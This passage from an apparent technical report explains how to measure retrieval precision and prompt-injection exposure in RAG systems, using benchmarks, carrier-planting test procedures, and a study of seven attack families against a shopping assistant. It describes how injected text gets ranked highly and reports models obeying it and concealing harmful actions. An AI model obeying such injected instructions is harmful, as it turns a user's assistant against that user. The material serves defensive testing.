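A relevant passage earns a credit of 1 at rank 1, 0.63 at rank 2, 0.50 at rank 3 and 0.43 at rank 4. A perfect ranking would have the three relevant passages in the first three places. Some tests also use grades such as "partly relevant" and "highly relevant", and give more credit to passages with higher grades.

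| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Precision@10 | 2 / 10 | 0.20 |
| Recall@10 | 2 / 3 | 0.67 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 / 1 | 1.00 |
| nDCG@10 | (1 + 0.43) / (1 + 0.63 + 0.50) | 0.67 |

Reciprocal rank gives this search a perfect score because it measures only the position of the first relevant passage. nDCG@10 reflects more of the ranking, but irrelevant passages after the last relevant one don't affect it. If the assistant admitted four passages instead of ten, precision would rise from 0.20 to 0.50 and the model would read 1,200 fewer tokens of outside text, but the other three scores, including nDCG@10, would stay the same.

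NVIDIA recommends recall@5 over nDCG@10 for most company RAG systems. Recall ignores the order of the passages, which is reasonable when the model receives all of them. But recall never falls as k grows, so a team that optimises it alone has a reason to admit more passages. A team also concerned about injection should report precision alongside recall, at the k the system actually uses.

The maximum possible precision@10 depends on how many passages in the collection are relevant to the question. If only one is relevant, even a perfect retriever scores 0.1, because the other nine admitted passages must be irrelevant. With three relevant passages, as in the expenses example, the maximum is 0.3. An average over many questions combines scores with different maximums, so a difference between two collections may only mean that one has more relevant passages per question.

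People comparing retrievers can avoid this by setting k to the number of relevant passages for each question. In the example, that gives a precision@3 of 0.33. But the low score is accurate as a measure of exposure. If one passage is relevant and the system admits ten, the model receives nine irrelevant passages, and the only way to reduce that number is to admit fewer passages, however good the ranking is. The same applies to questions the collection can't answer, where precision is zero regardless of the retriever's quality.

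### Counting tokens instead of passages

A relevant passage can also be mostly unnecessary. The passage at rank 1 may have 200 tokens, of which a single sentence tells the employee which form to use. Token-level precision counts only the needed text:

token precision = needed tokens admitted / all tokens admitted

If each of the two relevant passages contains 30 needed tokens, the total is 60 of the 2,000 admitted tokens. Token precision is therefore 3%, although passage precision is 20%.

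Token precision alone would give a high score to a system that admits one needed sentence and leaves out everything else. Intersection-over-union (IoU) also falls when needed text is missing. It is the number of needed tokens the system admitted, divided by the number of tokens that were needed, admitted or both. If the missed passage on foreign currency also has 30 needed tokens, the answer needs 90 in total, and IoU is 60 / (90 + 2,000 − 60), or about 3%.

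| What the system admits | Tokens | Token precision (%) | Token recall (%) | IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten passages | 2,000 | 3 | 67 | 3 |
| The two relevant passages | 400 | 15 | 67 | 14 |
| Only the needed sentences in them | 60 | 100 | 67 | 67 |

Even with perfect passage selection, 85% of the text in this example would be unnecessary. An instruction hidden in a relevant passage would be part of that 85%, and passage-level precision would not reveal it.

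Measuring token precision takes more work because judges have to mark the needed words, and they may disagree about where a needed span begins and ends. A sentence may also need nearby text to make sense, such as a heading that says which country a rule applies to, so some of the text that lowers token precision may still be useful. Annotators for BrowseComp-Plus marked supporting spans, but the published retrieval scores count whole documents, which average 5,179 words.

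### General retrieval benchmarks

Few public benchmarks report precision. Most report nDCG@10, which is useful for shortlisting retrievers but is a poor measure of how much unnecessary text a system retrieves.

BEIR, released in 2021, combines 18 datasets from fields such as medicine, finance and news. ZeroEntropy's *BEIR Benchmark* explains that developers usually train a model on one source and test it on the others without further training, and that the headline score is the average nDCG@10. *P2* traces BEIR to a problem with MS MARCO, the web collection most researchers then used for testing. Scores had levelled off, and models had become too specialised for that dataset.

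BEIR's own datasets are public too, so developers can train on them, deliberately or not. According to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces RTEB, a New Benchmark for Evaluating Retrieval Models* (2025), Hugging Face launched the Retrieval Embedding Benchmark (RTEB) in October 2025 with both private and open datasets, to measure how well models cope with new material. MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* lists 30 tasks in 22 languages for the multilingual version, which covers law, finance, code and health care. But its maintainers have temporarily removed the column of private results, which were the hardest to game, from the public leaderboard.

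RTEB is part of the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), whose headline score combines retrieval with other tasks. *MMTEB* describes the multilingual edition, which has more than 500 tasks in ten categories, including classification and clustering. The new model in *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) beats its predecessor on multilingual text mainly because it is better at classification and matching translated sentences, neither of which helps a staff assistant find the expenses policy. The ranking of models also depends heavily on how the scores are combined, according to *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (2026). A builder should look at the retrieval scores, preferably on the datasets closest to the system's own material.

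NVIDIA claims that its Nemotron-3-Embed-8B had the best results on the multilingual RTEB leaderboard as of July 16, 2026. A smaller model in the series, with about a billion parameters, averaged an nDCG@10 of 72.4 on a set that NVIDIA calls RTEB 16, compared with 60.5 for the company's previous text model of that size. NVIDIA is reporting on its own products, but the size of the gain suggests that small retrievers are still improving quickly.

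### When relevance takes reasoning

Scores are much lower when a question and its evidence have little wording or obvious meaning in common. BRIGHT tests these cases with 1,384 real queries from fields such as economics, mathematics and coding. *QReason* (2026) gives the example of a coding question whose relevant document can be recognised only by understanding the program's logic. Zhao and colleagues compared 13 retrievers on BRIGHT without a reranker. The best scored an nDCG@10 of 33.8, and BM25 scored 14.5.

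Scores from different papers may not be comparable, even on the same benchmark. *SmallReason-ColBERT* (2026) re-ran every public baseline with the same settings, because one earlier model's published results used a query length tuned separately for each part of BRIGHT.

Zhao and colleagues also built a harder version, BRIGHT-PRO, which measures whether a retriever finds everything the answer needs. Experts divided each of 739 questions into the aspects a good answer must cover, an average of 3.7 per question, and labelled passages for each aspect. The main score, α-nDCG, gives a passage half the credit if an earlier one has covered its aspect. ReasonIR-8B, a retriever trained for reasoning, scored higher than most of the general-purpose models on BRIGHT but came eleventh out of 13 on BRIGHT-PRO. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its training, which rewarded finding one relevant passage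 rather than a complete set.

If four passages in the model's context all give the same deadline for claims, ordinary precision counts all four as relevant, though one is enough to answer the question. Each of the other three is another place where an injected instruction could appear. α-nDCG gives less credit for such repetition, so it comes closer to measuring what the answer needs.

### Search agents and fixed collections

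A search agent writes its own queries, reads the results and searches again. Testing one on the live web is unreliable because pages and search engines keep changing. BrowseComp-Plus uses a fixed document collection so researchers can change the retriever or the model separately. TREC's RAG track also gives all participants the same collection and queries, but it uses new queries each year, so scores from different years don't form a single ranking.

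When Chen and colleagues searched with the complete question, BM25 had an nDCG@10 of 1.6 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best retriever they tested, had 20.3. They don't report precision, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. Qwen3's top five results included 14.5% of the evidence documents, and each question has 6.1 evidence documents on average. That is about 0.9 relevant documents out of five, a precision of around 18%.

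An agent makes up for weak retrieval by searching more, so it also reads more. GPT-5 with the Qwen3 retriever averaged 21.7 searches per question and received five results from each, or about 109 in total. It found 79% of the evidence, or about 4.8 documents per question. Many of the results were probably repeats, but even if half were, fewer than one in ten of the distinct documents were evidence.

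The unnecessary documents did little to improve the answers. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the labelled evidence and nothing else, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 35.4% when it searched with the Qwen3 retriever. Precise retrieval would therefore have both improved accuracy and reduced exposure, though no available retriever came close to that precision on these questions.

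Zhao and colleagues found that a retriever's ranking on single searches only loosely predicts how well it works for an agent. When they let a GPT-5-mini agent decide when to stop searching, it searched 5.1 times on average with the best retriever and 7.1 times with the weakest of the ten they tested. Answer quality was almost the same, at 4.43 and 4.35 out of 5. At five passages per search, the agent received about 26 passages with the better retriever and 36 with the weaker one. Grading only the answers would have missed most of this difference.

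The best published results on BrowseComp-Plus have improved since 2025. Hsu and colleagues reached 83.1% accuracy with GPT-5.5 and BM25, the highest in their comparison. They also got 74.6% with GPT-5 and BM25, up from 58.3% for the same pair in the earlier tests, after they adjusted BM25 for long documents, retrieved more results and gave the agent separate tools for searching and reading. In *T-Search*, Tsymboi, Latypov and colleagues (2026) trained an open model that searches in several rounds and passes at most ten passages to whichever model writes the answer. Its recall@10 was 65.4%, or 72.7% when they combined three runs.

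Precision can be a poor training target for such an agent. In early experiments, Tsymboi and colleagues found that rewards based on precision made the agent stop searching before it had enough evidence, so they rewarded recall instead. An agent can get perfect precision by returning one good passage, even if the question needs six. The cap of ten passages limits how much the answering model reads, but the search agent reads far more while searching.

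An auditor has to define "admitted" carefully for an agent. Hsu and colleagues separately record the documents that a search returned, those whose excerpts the agent viewed, those it opened, and those it cited. With GPT-5.5, the searches returned 94.7% of the evidence documents, but the agent viewed excerpts from only 73.6% and opened or cited 58.9%. Each search could return up to 1,000 documents, most of which never reached the model. Precision should cover everything that entered the context, including excerpts, because counting only the cited documents leaves out most of the text that could have contained an injection.

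### Automated scores for retrieved context

Teams without relevance judgments often use RAGAS, an open-source library that has a language model score each part of a RAG system. Two of its scores concern the retrieved text.

*RAGAS* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) defines context relevance as the fraction of sentences in the context that are needed to answer the question. The judging model picks out the needed sentences. This score is close to token-level precision. If every sentence in the expenses example has 20 tokens, the context has 100 sentences, three of which are needed, so the score is 0.03.

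Context precision, a later addition to the library, has a misleading name. The judge labels each passage useful or not, and the library calculates precision at the rank of each useful passage and averages the results. In the expenses example, precision is 1/1 at rank 1 and 2/4 at rank 4, so context precision is 0.75. A dashboard could show "context precision 75%" for a context in which eight of the ten passages are irrelevant. The score measures whether useful passages come first and ignores irrelevant passages after the last useful one. An operator can estimate how much unnecessary text the model reads by calculating plain precision@k from the same labels.

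The evidence that these scores match human judgment is limited. Es and colleagues built a test from 50 Wikipedia pages and asked two people which of two contexts was more relevant to a question. RAGAS agreed with them in 70% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement was 95% on whether the context supported an answer's claims. Es and colleagues report that the judging model, a version of GPT-3.5, had difficulty picking out the crucial sentences, especially from longer contexts.

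Newer models probably do better. But choosing the more relevant of two contexts is easier than estimating what share of a context is needed, so even high agreement on such a test wouldn't show that a score of 0.03 or 0.30 is accurate. A team can check the scores by marking the needed sentences in a few dozen of its own contexts by hand and comparing the resulting shares with the scores.

### How a carrier can leave every score unchanged

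Suppose the passage at rank 7 in the expenses example is a harmless hotel brochure. An attacker replaces it with a brochure of the same length that contains an injected instruction, and the ranking stays the same. Because both brochures are irrelevant, precision@10 stays at 0.20, recall@10 and nDCG@10 at 0.67, the reciprocal rank at 1, and token precision at 3%.

If the attacker instead adds a 20-token instruction to the expenses policy at rank 1, the passage still answers the question, so a judge should still label it relevant. None of the passage-level scores change. Token precision falls from 3.00% to 2.97%, a difference too small to distinguish from the normal variation between test runs.

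If a model judges relevance, the attack may raise the score. When the carrier at rank 7 repeats the employee's question and the judge labels it relevant for that reason, measured precision@10 rises from 0.20 to 0.30, and an operator would see an apparent improvement in retrieval just as the attack reached the model.

These measures don't detect the carrier because relevance judgments record only whether a passage helps answer the question. Public benchmarks have the same limitation, so a retriever's nDCG@10 on BEIR doesn't show how easily an attacker can get a document into its results. To measure exposure@k, an operator has to plant carriers in the test collection and label them separately, as Chang and colleagues did with their BEIR collections.

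## Measuring whether injected text reaches the model and is obeyed

An operator who plants carriers also has to track each one through the system, because the final answer doesn't show how far the carrier got. If the staff assistant answers the expenses question normally, the carrier may have been missing from the index, ranked too low to be retrieved, or read by the model and ignored. Only the last is evidence that the model resists injected instructions.

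### Tracing a carrier through the system

A test of the whole pipeline has six steps.

1. Copy the system and its collection, so that a successful attack can't reach real users or accounts.
2. Take questions from the assistant's logs and leave their wording alone. Chang and colleagues list shortcuts from earlier studies that guarantee retrieval, such as having the user ask for "the latest email" when that email is the carrier, or searching a collection that contains only one malicious text.
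3. Write a carrier for each question. It should ask for a harmless action that software can detect, such as a call to a dummy tool, and contain a marker, which is a string that occurs nowhere else. The set should include comments on useful pages, documents on nearby topics, and documents written to rank highly.
4. Add one carrier at a time and re-index it by the normal route, including text extraction and splitting. This route can strip out an instruction, cut it in two, or change the passage's rank.
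5. Run the question and record whether the marker is in the index, among the retriever's candidates and in the final context. Record separately whether the model carried out the instruction.
6. Run the same question without the carrier. Chang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the clean system had not already given the attacker's answer.

*RAG 架構的攻擊面全解* (Eric, 2026), a practitioner's post on the attack surface of RAG, shows that the logging can be done with a simple setup. The test used a retriever that counted matching words and two short documents: a refund policy and a carrier that shared words with the question. With k set to 1, the carrier was in the index but never reached the model. With k set to 2, it reached the model in all five runs, but the model gave the normal answer each time. Guo and Wei also record how far an attack moves a page in the ranking.

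Detecting a hijack requires more care than detecting the marker, because a model may quote the marker while refusing the instruction, or obey the instruction in different words. Eric therefore searched for exact strings and also read every answer himself. The check is less ambiguous for agents, because software can detect whether the model made the forbidden tool call.

### Exposure and obedience

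Exposure@k is the share of test cases in which the system admits the carrier, and obedience given exposure is the share of those cases in which the model is hijacked. When the attacker's aim is a hijack, the attack success rate is their product:

ASR = exposure@k × obedience given exposure

Suppose an auditor runs 200 expenses questions through the staff assistant, each with its own carrier, and gets these counts.

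| Stage | Cases | Share of the previous stage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier in the index | 200 | |
| Among the retriever's 100 candidates | 150 | 75 |
| Among the ten passages admitted | 60 | 40 |
| Hijack | 6 | 10 |

Exposure@10 is 60/200, or 30%, and obedience given exposure is 6/60, or 10%. The ASR is 3%.

A second assistant could have the same ASR with an exposure of 6% and an obedience rate of 50%. If an attacker then learns to get every carrier into the context and the obedience rates stay the same, the first assistant's ASR rises to 10% and the second's to 50%. Reporting only the original 3% ASR would hide this difference.

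An auditor can also measure the two factors separately. Measuring exposure doesn't require the model to generate answers, so an auditor can test thousands of questions with little compute. A frozen-context test measures obedience by putting the carrier straight into the context, so every run includes one. But multiplying the two results gives the right ASR only if the carriers that reach the context through retrieval are typical of those in the frozen test. A smaller end-to-end test, in which every carrier has to be indexed, retrieved and ranked, can check this.

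### Seven attacks in a complete pipeline

*Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of test on attacks in which sellers add text to a product page so that a shopping assistant will recommend the product. Earlier work had reported success rates of around 80% for the strongest of these attacks, but always with the altered page already in the model's context.

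Yin and colleagues used a public set of Amazon searches in which people had graded products for relevance. The retriever, either BM25 or an embedding model, sent its top ten products to a reranker. The reranker passed the top five to the generator, the model that writes the answer, and the generator recommended three. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, was both the reranker and the generator. For each query, the attacks altered a product that the reranker had ranked sixth or tenth, which would not otherwise have reached the generator. Each attack had 800 targets, from 200 queries for each of the two retrievers and two starting positions per query.

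The seven attacks belong to three families:

- A fixed override instruction is the same for every product and tells the model to drop its normal criteria.
- Three attacks use a second language model to revise the added text over several rounds. TAP produces instructions and claims aimed at the model. CORE-review and CORE-reason produce text in the style of a customer's review or a buying guide.
- Three gradient-based attacks (STS, SRP and RAF) use the target model's internal weights to search for effective strings of tokens.

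The table averages the two retrievers' results for products that started in tenth place. "Success" means the product's title appeared among the three recommendations. In the frozen version, the altered page kept its old place among the ten candidates, but the reranker still ran.

| Attack | Retrieved in top ten (%) | Exposure@5 (%) | Success, end to end (%) | Success, retrieval frozen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
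| Fixed override | 59.3 | 20.5 | 14.8 | 43.5 |
| CORE-review | 92.3 | 61.3 | 46.8 | 55.0 |
| CORE-reason | 94.8 | 67.5 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| TAP | 88.3 | 43.0 | 40.3 | 56.8 |
| SRP | 76.8 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| RAF | 76.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| STS | 71.3 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Average | 79.9 | 29.0 | 22.7 | 30.0 |

About a fifth of the altered pages dropped out at retrieval. Pages with the fixed override dropped out most often, because its text is unrelated to the shopper's query and dilutes the page. With BM25, the override's success rate fell from 41% to 12%. Exposure@5 fell from 65% to 15.5%, while the share of exposed cases that succeeded rose from 63% to 77%, so the whole decline came from lower exposure.

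CORE-reason did better end to end than it did with retrieval frozen. Its text repeats the shopper's query several times, which raised the page in the ranking, especially with embedding search.

The gradient-based attacks succeeded in at most 2% of cases. Their success rate was already only 1% to 2% with retrieval frozen, because the reranker rarely put them in the top five, so retrieval was not the main reason for the low rate.

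Yin and colleagues conclude that earlier tests substantially overstated the threat, but their results for products that started in sixth place don't support this as a general rule. For those products, average attack success was about 33% both with retrieval frozen and end to end. Success for the fixed override fell from 45% with retrieval frozen to 29% end to end, but it rose from 56% to 70% for CORE-reason and from 58% to 66% for CORE-review. A test with retrieval frozen can therefore underestimate an attack that also improves a page's rank.

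### The reranker reads the injection first

Yin and colleagues also isolated the reranker's effect by keeping retrieval fixed, with the altered page in tenth place. Reranking the ten pages raised attack success by an average of 16.5 percentage points compared with sending them all straight to the generator. The gain was 25.5 points for the four stronger attacks and 4.5 for the gradient-based ones. Passing on only the top five pages reduced success by 4.6 points on average, and by 17 for TAP, whose pages often ended up between sixth and tenth.

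A reranker built on a language model reads the injected text before the generator does, so an instruction to rank a page first can influence it directly. In this pipeline, pages near the end of the input also influenced the reranker more easily. When Yin and colleagues moved pages with the fixed override from sixth to tenth place in the input, the share that reached the reranker's top three rose from 31% to 66%. The same move slightly reduced success against the generator alone. Placing every carrier in the same position would therefore give a misleading result for at least one of the two stages.

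An attack can count as a success in this study even if the model didn't obey the injected text. The generator recommends three of the five products it reads, so a random choice would include any given product 60% of the time. The fixed override's 77% with BM25, from 31 exposed cases, isn't far above 60%. TAP's 98%, from 81 cases, is much harder to explain by chance. A control that put the original page, without the added text, in the same place among the five would separate obedience from chance selection.

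The study also covers only product search with one model, which Yin and colleagues chose partly because earlier work had found it vulnerable. The pages contained only titles and bullet points, without the sales history or ratings that a real shop could use. The system had no query rewriting and no tools, so the results are little help in estimating how often an agent would send an email or leak a file.

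### A detector tested on familiar attacks

Yin and colleagues also tested guards, which are classifiers that flag injected text. Prompt Guard, a small model from Meta, detected the fixed override well but scored close to zero on the CORE attacks and TAP. CORE text looks like ordinary promotion, so a detector trained to find commands has little to detect. In this report's terms, CORE text is closer to knowledge poisoning than to indirect prompt injection.

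Yin and colleagues then fine-tuned Prompt Guard on examples of all seven attacks from 104 queries. Its F1 score on a test with equal numbers of altered and clean pages was 97.3% according to their summary, but 96.9% in their detailed results. F1 combines the share of attacks the guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. With one altered page for every nine clean ones, F1 fell to 81.2%, and about 29% of the alarms were false.

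Those figures imply that the guard flagged roughly 4% of clean pages. At that rate, an assistant that admits ten clean passages per question would get about one false alarm every two or three questions. The error rate on a shared drive could be quite different, since the guard was trained and tested only on product pages. The test also used new queries with the same seven attacks as in training, so the score doesn't predict how well the guard would detect a new attack.

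### Is retrieval an open vulnerability?

Chang and colleagues call retrieval "a critical open vulnerability", but Yin and colleagues, who tested different attackers than Chang's group did, find that it filters out many attacks.

Chang and colleagues optimised each carrier to rank highly for one query. Most of the attacks that Yin and colleagues tested were designed to influence a ranking model or the final answer, and were added to a page that already ranked sixth or tenth. They were not optimised to survive the first search, so it is unsurprising that they often lowered the page's rank. The exception, CORE-reason, raised the rank because it repeated the query.

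The results are compatible because retrieval removes many carriers written without retrieval in mind but few of those designed to be retrieved. Yin and colleagues did not test a carrier with an optimised prefix, so it is still unknown how a reranker would treat one. An auditor should include both kinds of carrier and report the results for each separately, because a combined average depends on the proportion of each in the test.

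### How often current models obey

Most published figures for frontier models come from frozen-context tests, so they estimate how often a model obeys injected text once it has read it. The largest public source is a competition run by the security company Gray Swan with AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Each participant filled in one piece of outside content in a prepared conversation, such as an email the agent had just opened, so the model always read the injected text.

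Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are lower than the hijack rates because most scenarios also required the model's final reply to hide the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the other conditions in about 53% of those. The 16% figure is more relevant to an operator worried about data theft, since the theft does harm even if the reply reveals it.

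Unlike most real attackers, the participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They also ran most models with extended reasoning off, and participants put more effort into some scenarios than others.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives results for newer models on a benchmark built from a later round of the competition. The benchmark contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, chosen because they worked on several models. A single attempt succeeded in 0.2% of cases against Opus 5 and 3.1% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Within 15 attempts, the rates were 2.0% and 20.0%. Two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, did worse, at 30.4% and 43.9%.

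OpenAI's own tests ranked the three models in the opposite order. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports average indirect injection success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. The companies used different attacks and scenarios, and each was testing its own products, so neither ranking is a reliable basis for choosing a model.

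Whether a model obeys injected text also depends on the task. The next table shows results from Anthropic's tests, which used attacks developed by an automated attacker for coding and computer use, and by professional testers for web browsing. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success. All the models used extended reasoning and had no added safeguards.

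| Model | Coding | Computer use | Web browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31%, 7 of 40 | 2.25%, 4 of 14 | 0.93%, 9 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45%, 8 of 40 | 0.82%, 4 of 14 | 29.7%, 71 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 |

Mythos 5 obeyed fewer than one in 200 injected instructions while coding and almost one in three while browsing. The attacks and the number of attempts differed between the two tests, so the gap isn't purely an effect of the task, but it is large enough that the coding score would badly mislead someone choosing a model for a browsing agent. With Anthropic's strongest set of added safeguards switched on, no attack in the browsing test succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5.

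These rates are far below those for the open models that Chang and colleagues tested. Most of those models obeyed on nearly every collection once the carrier was in the context. An auditor therefore has to measure obedience on the model the system uses, with its real prompt and tools, and measure it again when the model changes.

### How many trials are enough

If a test finds no hijacks, the true rate can still be well above zero. For n independent trials and a true rate p, the chance of seeing no hijacks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, approximately 3/n.

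| Independent trials with no hijack | Highest rate still plausible (%) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45 |
| 15 | 18 |
| 100 | 3.0 |
| 300 | 1.0 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 |

Eric's five clean runs are therefore compatible with a model that obeys almost half the time, and he does not conclude from them that RAG is safe. How well a test measures obedience depends on the number of exposures. If exposure is 15%, an end-to-end test with 100 questions exposes the model to the injected text only about 15 times, and a clean result is still compatible with an obedience rate of up to 18%.

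The table also assumes independent trials, and repeated runs of one question are not independent. They share a carrier, a set of competing passages and a task, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If an auditor runs each of q questions m times, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same question, the test is worth roughly this many independent trials:

effective trials = q × m / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

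With 50 questions, 20 runs each and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same question, the 1,000 runs give about as much information as 95 independent runs. If none produced a hijack, the auditor could rule out rates above about 3%, rather than the 0.3% that 1,000 independent runs would allow. Running 1,000 different questions once each would be far more informative if the carriers also differed.

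Anthropic's results show how strong this clustering can be. In the computer-use test, Opus 5 failed in 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%), all in one scenario, where the failure rate was about 7.5%. If scenarios are counted instead of attempts, one of the 14 had any failures, and the 95% confidence interval for the underlying share of such scenarios is 0.2% to 34%.

The benchmark figures for GPT-5.6 Sol follow the same pattern. If each attempt independently had a 3.1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 38% of cases. The reported figure is 20%, which is consistent with some scenarios being much easier to attack than others.

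Dziemian and colleagues report a 4.82% attack success rate against tool-using agents, with a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. Given how narrow the interval is, they appear to have treated every attempt as independent. But participants reused attacks that worked, and one template accounts for 63 nearly identical successes across 21 scenarios. Resampling whole scenarios or participants would give a more realistic interval because it keeps related attempts together.

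To compare two versions of a system, an auditor should run both on the same cases and look at those where the results differ. Suppose a new reranker prevents 12 hijacks that the old one allowed, but allows 3 that the old one prevented. By McNemar's test, if differences in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time, so the improvement is probably real.

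Yin and colleagues used this method to compare BM25 with embedding search on 55 shared queries. Only the CORE-reason attack differed consistently across both starting positions and both kinds of test, reaching the top five about 20 percentage points more often with embedding search. They call the retriever's effect on the other attacks negligible, but 55 queries are too few to rule out moderate differences. In a test that combined all the attacks, the attacks were somewhat more effective with embedding search.

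### Testing against attackers who adapt

Adding more attacks to a test doesn't help if they are all old. A developer can tune a filter or train a model until it passes a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker who sees which ones fail can then write new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues for adaptive tests, in which the attacker knows the defence and keeps revising the attack. Dziemian and colleagues cite it as evidence that such attacks easily get past defences with reported attack success rates of 0%.

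Anthropic cites the same paper as a warning against static benchmarks. It has stopped reporting an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because its models had been at or near the maximum score for several releases. The replacement benchmark also uses fixed attacks, so Anthropic adds tests with an automated attacker that uses search and reinforcement learning. In the coding test, this attacker isn't fully adaptive because it was optimised on earlier models and then applied to the new ones. An attacker trained on Opus 5 might achieve a success rate above 0.56%.

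The competition suggests that persistence matters, because successful attacks accumulated at a roughly steady rate against every model, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the toughest model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the others. Attacks that had worked on the weak Qwen3 VL model never succeeded against Opus 4.5. An auditor who collects attacks on a cheap open model and replays them against a stronger one will therefore tend to underestimate the risk.

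Gray Swan has kept running the competition with new scenarios. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026 and describes a three-week public bug bounty against agents deployed in real products, which should be closer to real conditions than a prepared conversation.

An adaptive attacker must get injected text past several stages of a RAG system. Text that would manipulate the generator may never be retrieved, and changes that help it rank may make it easier for a guard to detect. Yin and colleagues found that success against one stage often didn't carry over to the next, but they tested existing attacks without revising them against the full pipeline. A tester should be able to see which stage stopped each attack, revise the text, and try again on the complete system.

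The result depends on how much the tester knew and how many attempts were allowed, so both belong in the report next to the ASR. Testing the attack on held-out questions shows whether it works beyond the cases it was tuned on. A failed attack shows only that this tester failed within this budget. After any change to the retriever, reranker, guard or model, the tester needs a new chance to adapt the attack, because replaying the old carriers would only measure resistance to attacks designed for the previous version.

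## Choosing passage size, number of passages and reranking

An operator can change retrieval precision and exposure to prompt injection through a handful of settings, most of which don't change the answering model. The first is what goes into the index, which the operator decides before anyone asks a question. The last is whether the model receives any outside text.

Much of the evidence on these settings comes from studies of knowledge poisoning, not prompt injection. The retrieval results should largely apply to both, because a passage carrying an injected instruction also has to match the question and outrank legitimate passages. The results on answers may not, since a model can fail to follow a planted instruction and still repeat a false deadline from a poisoned passage.

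Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest of these experiments in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, testing 432 combinations of dataset, retriever, k, passage size, overlap, answering model and number of databases on 100 matched pairs of questions from HotpotQA and MS MARCO. For each question, they planted a passage that opened with the question and a false answer. They used regression to estimate the average effect of each setting.

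### Who can write, and what a query can search

If the retriever answers a question about expenses by searching only the policies that the finance department publishes, it can't return the hotel's brochure from the shared drive, however well the brochure matches. It also returns fewer unneeded tokens, because the search excludes the old newsletter. However, this restriction can lower recall, since a colleague's useful note about claims in foreign currency may also be on the shared drive.

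Company search tools commonly restrict results to files that the user can read. This protects confidential files but does little against injection, because the attacker wants the user to have access to the file containing the injected instructions. In the GeminiJack example, the attacker shared the document with employees. An operator should also record who can write to each source and, for sensitive questions, search only the sources that few people can write to.

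This filter should run before the ranking. Suppose the retriever picks its ten best passages from the whole collection and the filter then discards the eight that came from the shared drive. The model gets only two passages, even if the policies contained other good ones. Filtering first keeps out any injected instructions in the shared drive just as well, and lets policy passages fill the other eight places.

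Adding a clean source can also help. When Pereira and colleagues added a second, unpoisoned copy of the database, the planted passage ranked 1.7 places lower on average and attack success fell by 4.4 percentage points. Poisoning the second copy as well raised attack success by 6.2 points, which more than cancelled the gain. The benefit probably came from duplicates of clean passages taking up places in the results. In a real system, those duplicates would add unneeded tokens.

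### Passage size and overlap

A long passage can contain both the sentence the employee needs and a planted instruction, in which case the system must retrieve both or neither. Shorter passages can separate them, and we can calculate how often with simple arithmetic.

Suppose the needed sentence in the expenses policy ends 60 tokens before a planted comment begins. If each passage is L tokens long, a new passage starts every s tokens, and the boundaries fall at random, the chance that some passage contains text from both is (L − 60) / s, capped at 100% and zero when L is 60 or less. The spacing s equals L unless neighbouring passages share some text, which makes s smaller.

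| Passage length (tokens) | Both in one passage, no overlap (%) | Both in one passage, overlap of a quarter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 85 | 100 |
| 200 | 70 | 93 |
| 100 | 40 | 53 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 |

Overlap between passages helps recall because a boundary is less likely to cut a needed sentence in two. But it also makes an injected instruction more likely to stay in the same passage as the answer. Overlapping passages by a quarter of their length adds a third more passages to the index, and if the system puts two neighbouring passages in the prompt, the model reads their shared text twice.

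Once the comment is in its own passage, it has to match the question on its own text. This makes a careless attack harder, since bare instructions never reached the top five in the tests by Chang and colleagues. A builder can separate the comment from the policy above it more reliably by starting a new passage wherever the author changes.

Moderate changes in passage size may have very little effect. Pereira and colleagues compared passages of 512 and 768 tokens, and overlaps of 64 and 100 tokens. They found no consistent difference in exposure, attack success or correct answers. Their planted text was a compact paragraph written to match the question, so it would usually fit inside a passage of either size.

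Much smaller passages can break up a planted document. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested passages of 128 characters (roughly one sentence), 256 characters and 512 characters. They divided the query's similarity to the document's best passage by its similarity to the whole document. For three existing poisoning attacks, the median ratio at 128 characters was 0.30 to 0.34, so splitting the document removed most of its match to the query.

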